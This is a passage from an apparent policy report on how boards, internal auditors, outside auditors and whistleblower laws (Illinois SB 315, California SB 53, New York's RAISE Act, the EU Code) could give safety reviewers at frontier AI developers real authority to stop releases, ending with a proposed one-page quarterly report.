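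Studies of offshore oil differ on how well safety climate surveys predict incidents. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* surveyed 2,188 people in one company and found that installations with worse scores had more leaks over the following 12 months. The survey explained more of the differences in leaks between the 28 installations than technical indicators did. In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) examined whether earlier surveys could have warned managers of three near-disasters on Norwegian installations. A year before the event, only one of the three had scored below the industry average, and the trends were so slight that managers might well have done nothing.

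The two results are compatible, because a weak tendency can show up clearly in the average across 28 installations without reliably predicting what happens at any one of them. An AI developer's board is in the same position as the managers of a single installation, so it should expect more false alarms and missed warnings than the averages suggest.

Naval aviation gave a less favourable result, despite having far more data. O'Connor and colleagues found that 3 of the 12 survey questions had limited value in predicting which squadrons would have a mishap. On one of these, contrary to what a commander might expect, aircrews in the riskier squadrons agreed more strongly that persistently breaking the rules would damage a flyer's career. The researchers took this as a sign that blame and punishment do not improve safety.

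In a meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Employees think less of their company's safety after an accident, so an AI developer that surveys reviewers just after a public incident may be measuring their reaction to it rather than an early sign of the next one. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate, which is a reason to include a survey question about it.

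The evidence is thinnest for the rarest and worst accidents. *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, a review of 174 documents, found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of a major accident. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* notes that people looking back at major accidents repeatedly find weaknesses in management, although the connection between those weaknesses and the underlying errors is ambiguous. It also found that indicators of everyday injuries do not necessarily reflect the risk of an explosion or a toxic release.

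An inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found that companies like BP should not treat figures on personal safety, such as falls and cuts, as measures of whether their plants were safe from explosions (Hopkins, 2009, *Thinking about process safety*). AI developers could make the same mistake. A developer might have excellent figures on offensive language and wrong answers, which it can measure every day, but know very little about whether reviewers could stop a model that helps people make weapons.

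The nuclear industry partly makes up for the rarity of accidents by studying smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, that happen often enough to count. AI developers could likewise count the serious faults they discover after approving a model, keeping the definition of "serious" the same throughout. After two or three years, a developer would have some idea whether short reviews and reports of pressure had been followed by more of these faults. It could then drop the indicators that had not predicted them.

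## What boards, auditors and staff can see

Warning signs help only if someone outside management sees them and can act. Directors can stop a release but mostly read what executives send them, while auditors can read the original records but have no power to stop a release. Staff see the pressure as it happens but may risk their jobs by reporting it.

### What directors have to ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to try to monitor the risks most critical to their company. The leading recent case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but nothing in the minutes suggested that the board had heard about them. The board had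 no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because directors must at least make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them.

In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee focused on financial risks, and that the company had no process for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the judge let the main claims proceed, the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

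Neither court found the directors liable, because each was deciding only whether the case could continue. Directors who set up a reporting system and read the reports are largely safe from liability, even if they miss a danger. The duty therefore gives a board a reason to ask about stop authority, but it doesn't require the company to give anyone that authority.

A board can arrange to hear from reviewers directly instead of relying on executives, who at OpenAI don't have to tell the board about an override. Whenever reviewers had an objection serious enough to delay a release, they could send it in their own words to directors and management at the same time, so no executive would have to decide whether to pass it on.

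Meetings without management would bring out concerns that nobody has written down. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet their internal auditors separately from management. A safety committee could do the same with reviewers, and ask whether they would have stopped any release that quarter if the decision had been theirs. These sessions should be on every agenda, because asking for one amounts to accusing the boss if they happen only on request.

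The board should also have to approve a reviewer's removal. That rule needs to cover transfers, pay cuts and lost duties as well as dismissal, because the expert panel found that managers at Boeing could retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Approving every pay decision would take too much of a board's time, so the rule might cover only senior reviewers and anyone who objected in the past year.

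Even with all three arrangements, directors will not see a concern that a reviewer decides not to raise. Few directors could judge a model's test results themselves. They need someone who can examine the records for them.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Many large companies divide risk management into three "lines". At an AI developer, the product and research teams would be the first line, because they create the risk and are responsible for it. Safety reviewers would be the second, and would advise, monitor and challenge those teams. Internal audit is the third. It reports to the board and checks whether the safety reviewers were able to do their job, rather than reviewing models itself.

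Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. The studies Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they cover other industries, not frontier developers. An audit team that looks only at the accounts is of little use for safety.

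An internal auditor can obtain most of the data used for the indicators: review timestamps, drafts, deployment logs and personnel records. Telephone calls leave no such record. An auditor who finds a problem can tell the board but cannot hold up the release.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits cover safety committees, release decisions and controls on overrides. They rate these audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, because auditors mainly read documents and interview people. But well-documented governance can hide technical failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit of stop authority should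 therefore also retest some approved models.

Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between audits. They consider yearly audits adequate for governance because decision rights change slowly. That now looks optimistic, since Anthropic adopted at least four versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which a company could start after an event such as a release without the required sign-off. Combining a yearly audit with rapid reviews seems more realistic than a full audit every quarter, which would take up a lot of the reviewers' time.

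Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit. Even without threats, an auditor whose budget depends on the chief executive, or who hopes to move into a product team, may soften a finding after management comments on the draft. Directors can look for this by comparing drafts with final reports and asking about anything that disappeared. They can also control the audit team's budget and the appointment of its head.

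Hiring an outside firm would help less than it might seem, because the firm may also want to sell consultancy services to the developer, and the developer may refuse to show it the most sensitive evidence. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an employee who reports to the board runs the audits and brings in specialists. They also recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit controls they helped design.

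### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

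One clause bears directly on stop authority. It requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could reasonably take this as a reason to ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release, who sets that person's pay, and what happened after the last objection. A less thorough auditor could check only an organisation chart and a job description.

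The audit tests compliance with the act, which mainly requires a developer to follow the framework it wrote. If that framework lets the chief executive accept a risk over a reviewer's objection, as OpenAI's does, an override may comply with the act. The SEC's examiners are similarly limited because they can't regulate rating agencies' methods. But the auditor must explain any material deviation from the requirements and the reasons for it, so an override that broke the framework should appear in the report.

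The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as banks chose and paid their rating agencies. The act bans financial interests between the two and any payment that depends on the audit's result, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Directors could reduce this temptation by appointing the auditor themselves for several years at a time.

Outsiders will see less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can also ask the developer for access to the report, but the act allows redactions and gives neither an explicit right to the unredacted version. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act doesn't give the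 auditor or the state the power to hold back a model.

### What staff may report, and to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives staff more protection than the other new state laws passed before Illinois acted. It applies mainly to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nearly all safety reviewers should qualify. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. Because reports to managers are covered, a reviewer's ordinary written objection to a dangerous release may count as a protected report.

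The law also shifts the burden of proof after a dismissal or demotion. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the decision, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. This would matter in a dispute like the one over the identical negative reviews of two Boeing engineers.

Whether an employee can report an override depends on the developer's framework. At the imagined developer, a committee member knows that the filter against bioweapons requests is failing and that the chief executive plans to release the model on Thursday. If the framework forbids release without an adequate filter, the release would break California law and any employee could report it, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If the framework lets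 the chief executive accept the risk, the committee member can report the release only with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that uncertainty about whether a risk qualifies will discourage people from reporting. It also notes that the law leaves out contractors, who do much of the safety testing, and that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000. A successful lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

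Developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This gives the board a regular source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But it is far too slow when a release is planned for days after a concern is reported, because directors might not see the report for three months. The state might not be able to intervene either. The Institute for Law & AI found that California's emergency services office lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate unless someone has broken the law.

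| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| Must the framework cover review before extensive internal use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | It must cover risks throughout the model's life |
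| Yearly outside audit? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anonymous internal channel? | Yes | No | Yes | Not specifically |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds little for staff. Legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the final version has no whistleblower section. New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors, as well as people who report a serious danger even if the danger breaks no law. The RAISE Act's most useful feature for stop authority may be a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office can consider additional reporting requirements and could, for example, ask developers how often management overrides a safety objection.

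The EU Code deals more directly with how a company makes decisions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory's framework must describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks, and every update must include a log of what changed and why. Gomez and colleagues add that signatories must assign responsibility for checking these processes and report the results to the board or its equivalent. The Code doesn't require an outsider to do the checking. Its drafters also recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel at the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission opened one in November 2025.

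Confidentiality agreements have limited what staff say. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity this way, and it released former employees from the agreements. California and Illinois now forbid contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

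Neither state's list of permitted recipients includes journalists or outside researchers. A reviewer could therefore be protected for sending a memo to the attorney general but fired for sending it to a newspaper. Developers have good reason to punish leaks, since a safety report could describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. But after dismissals like OpenAI's in October 2026, staff may fear lawful reporting too. Both laws require developers to tell covered employees their rights, and naming the permitted recipients in that notice would help reduce this fear.

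### A proposal for a one-page quarterly report

The legal channels bring the board individual complaints but don't show the trend. To show it, internal audit could compile a one-page report from the original records and send it to the directors and the senior reviewers at the same time. Management could attach comments but not edit the page. The example uses the imagined developer's first and third quarters, plus a few invented entries.

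| Field | First quarter (baseline) | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and refusals | 12 and 3 | 12 and 1 |
| Objections at final review | 7 | 3 |
| Overrides, and how many had written reasons | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Releases with safety conditions unmet | 1 | 4 |
| Median review time, working days | 15 | 8 |
| Launch dates fixed before review | 3 | 7 |
| Updates that skipped review | 5 | 11 |
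| Rule changes that made approval easier | 0 | 1 |
| Senior reviewers or recent objectors who left, moved or lost duties | 0 | 2 |
| Reviewers reporting pressure | 2 of 20 | 5 of 18 |
| Serious faults found by retesting five approved models | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewers' statement, unedited | None | "We asked for another week on the September update." |
| Board decision required? | No | Yes |

Reviewer hours and the handling of inconclusive evidence are missing because someone has to read timesheets and memos to measure them, a task that fits better in the yearly audit.

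Under the proposed rule, three kinds of change would need the board's approval before they took effect:

- an override of an objection about a capability threshold or its safeguards
- a rule change that would let through a model the old rule blocked
- the removal, transfer or demotion of a senior reviewer or recent objector

The board's safety committee would have three working days to decide, and the release or change would wait until it did. Review of the most dangerous models would then pause the action under review, even at a company where review is now advisory.

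The board would also have to make a decision at the end of a quarter if a retest had found a serious fault that reviewers missed. The same would apply if at least three of the five measures from unmet conditions to reported pressure, leaving out rule changes and departures, were twice as bad as in the baseline quarter. Review time would count as twice as bad if it had halved. The directors could add staff, lengthen reviews, suspend releases or accept the situation, but they would have to record their reasons before the next major release.

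In the example, unmet conditions, early launch dates, skipped reviews and reported pressure have all more than doubled by the third quarter, so the rule applies. In the second quarter, only unmet conditions had doubled. If the board compared each quarter with the previous one instead of the fixed baseline, it would never find more than one measure that had doubled, and the decline would continue without a decision. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake with the O-rings.

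The limits are guesses, and real data would probably require different ones. Several measures could double in one busy quarter without anyone losing authority, so the rule requires a decision, not an automatic halt. Directors should reset the baseline only by a recorded vote. Otherwise, management could ask for a new one whenever the figures looked bad.

### Delay, paperwork and lawsuits

The delay should be modest. The imagined developer had four overrides in a year, so if all of them concerned dangerous capabilities and the committee took its full three days each time, releases would be delayed by 12 working days in total. A single delay could still be expensive if a rival launched that week. Delaying an urgent security fix might be more dangerous than releasing it immediately, so the committee would need a way to meet within hours.

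Paperwork is a more persistent problem. Reviewers who expect an audit may record every small doubt to protect themselves, and directors may then miss the important one. Audits also require interviews and documents from reviewers, whose shortage of time already worries the board, so a badly designed audit could leave them less time to examine the models. To limit this, the developer could collect figures automatically from existing systems and ask for a written opinion only when a reviewer wants to delay a release, refuse it or attach conditions.

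Lawyers are likely to object most strongly to the written record. If a model later harmed someone, a memo showing that management overruled a warning could be strong evidence against the company. Illinois exempts audit papers held by the state from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't protect the company's own copies in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might advise reviewers to raise objections by phone, or to send them all through the legal department to keep them confidential. Either practice could also hide the objections from the board and the auditor.

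Directors, though, also face legal risk if their records leave out safety. The Blue Bell and Boeing suits went ahead partly because the boards' records contained so little about it. A short record of what the reviewer found, what management decided and why would help directors show that they had tried to monitor the risk. It might still hurt the company if someone the model had harmed sued, especially if the reasons for the override were poor.
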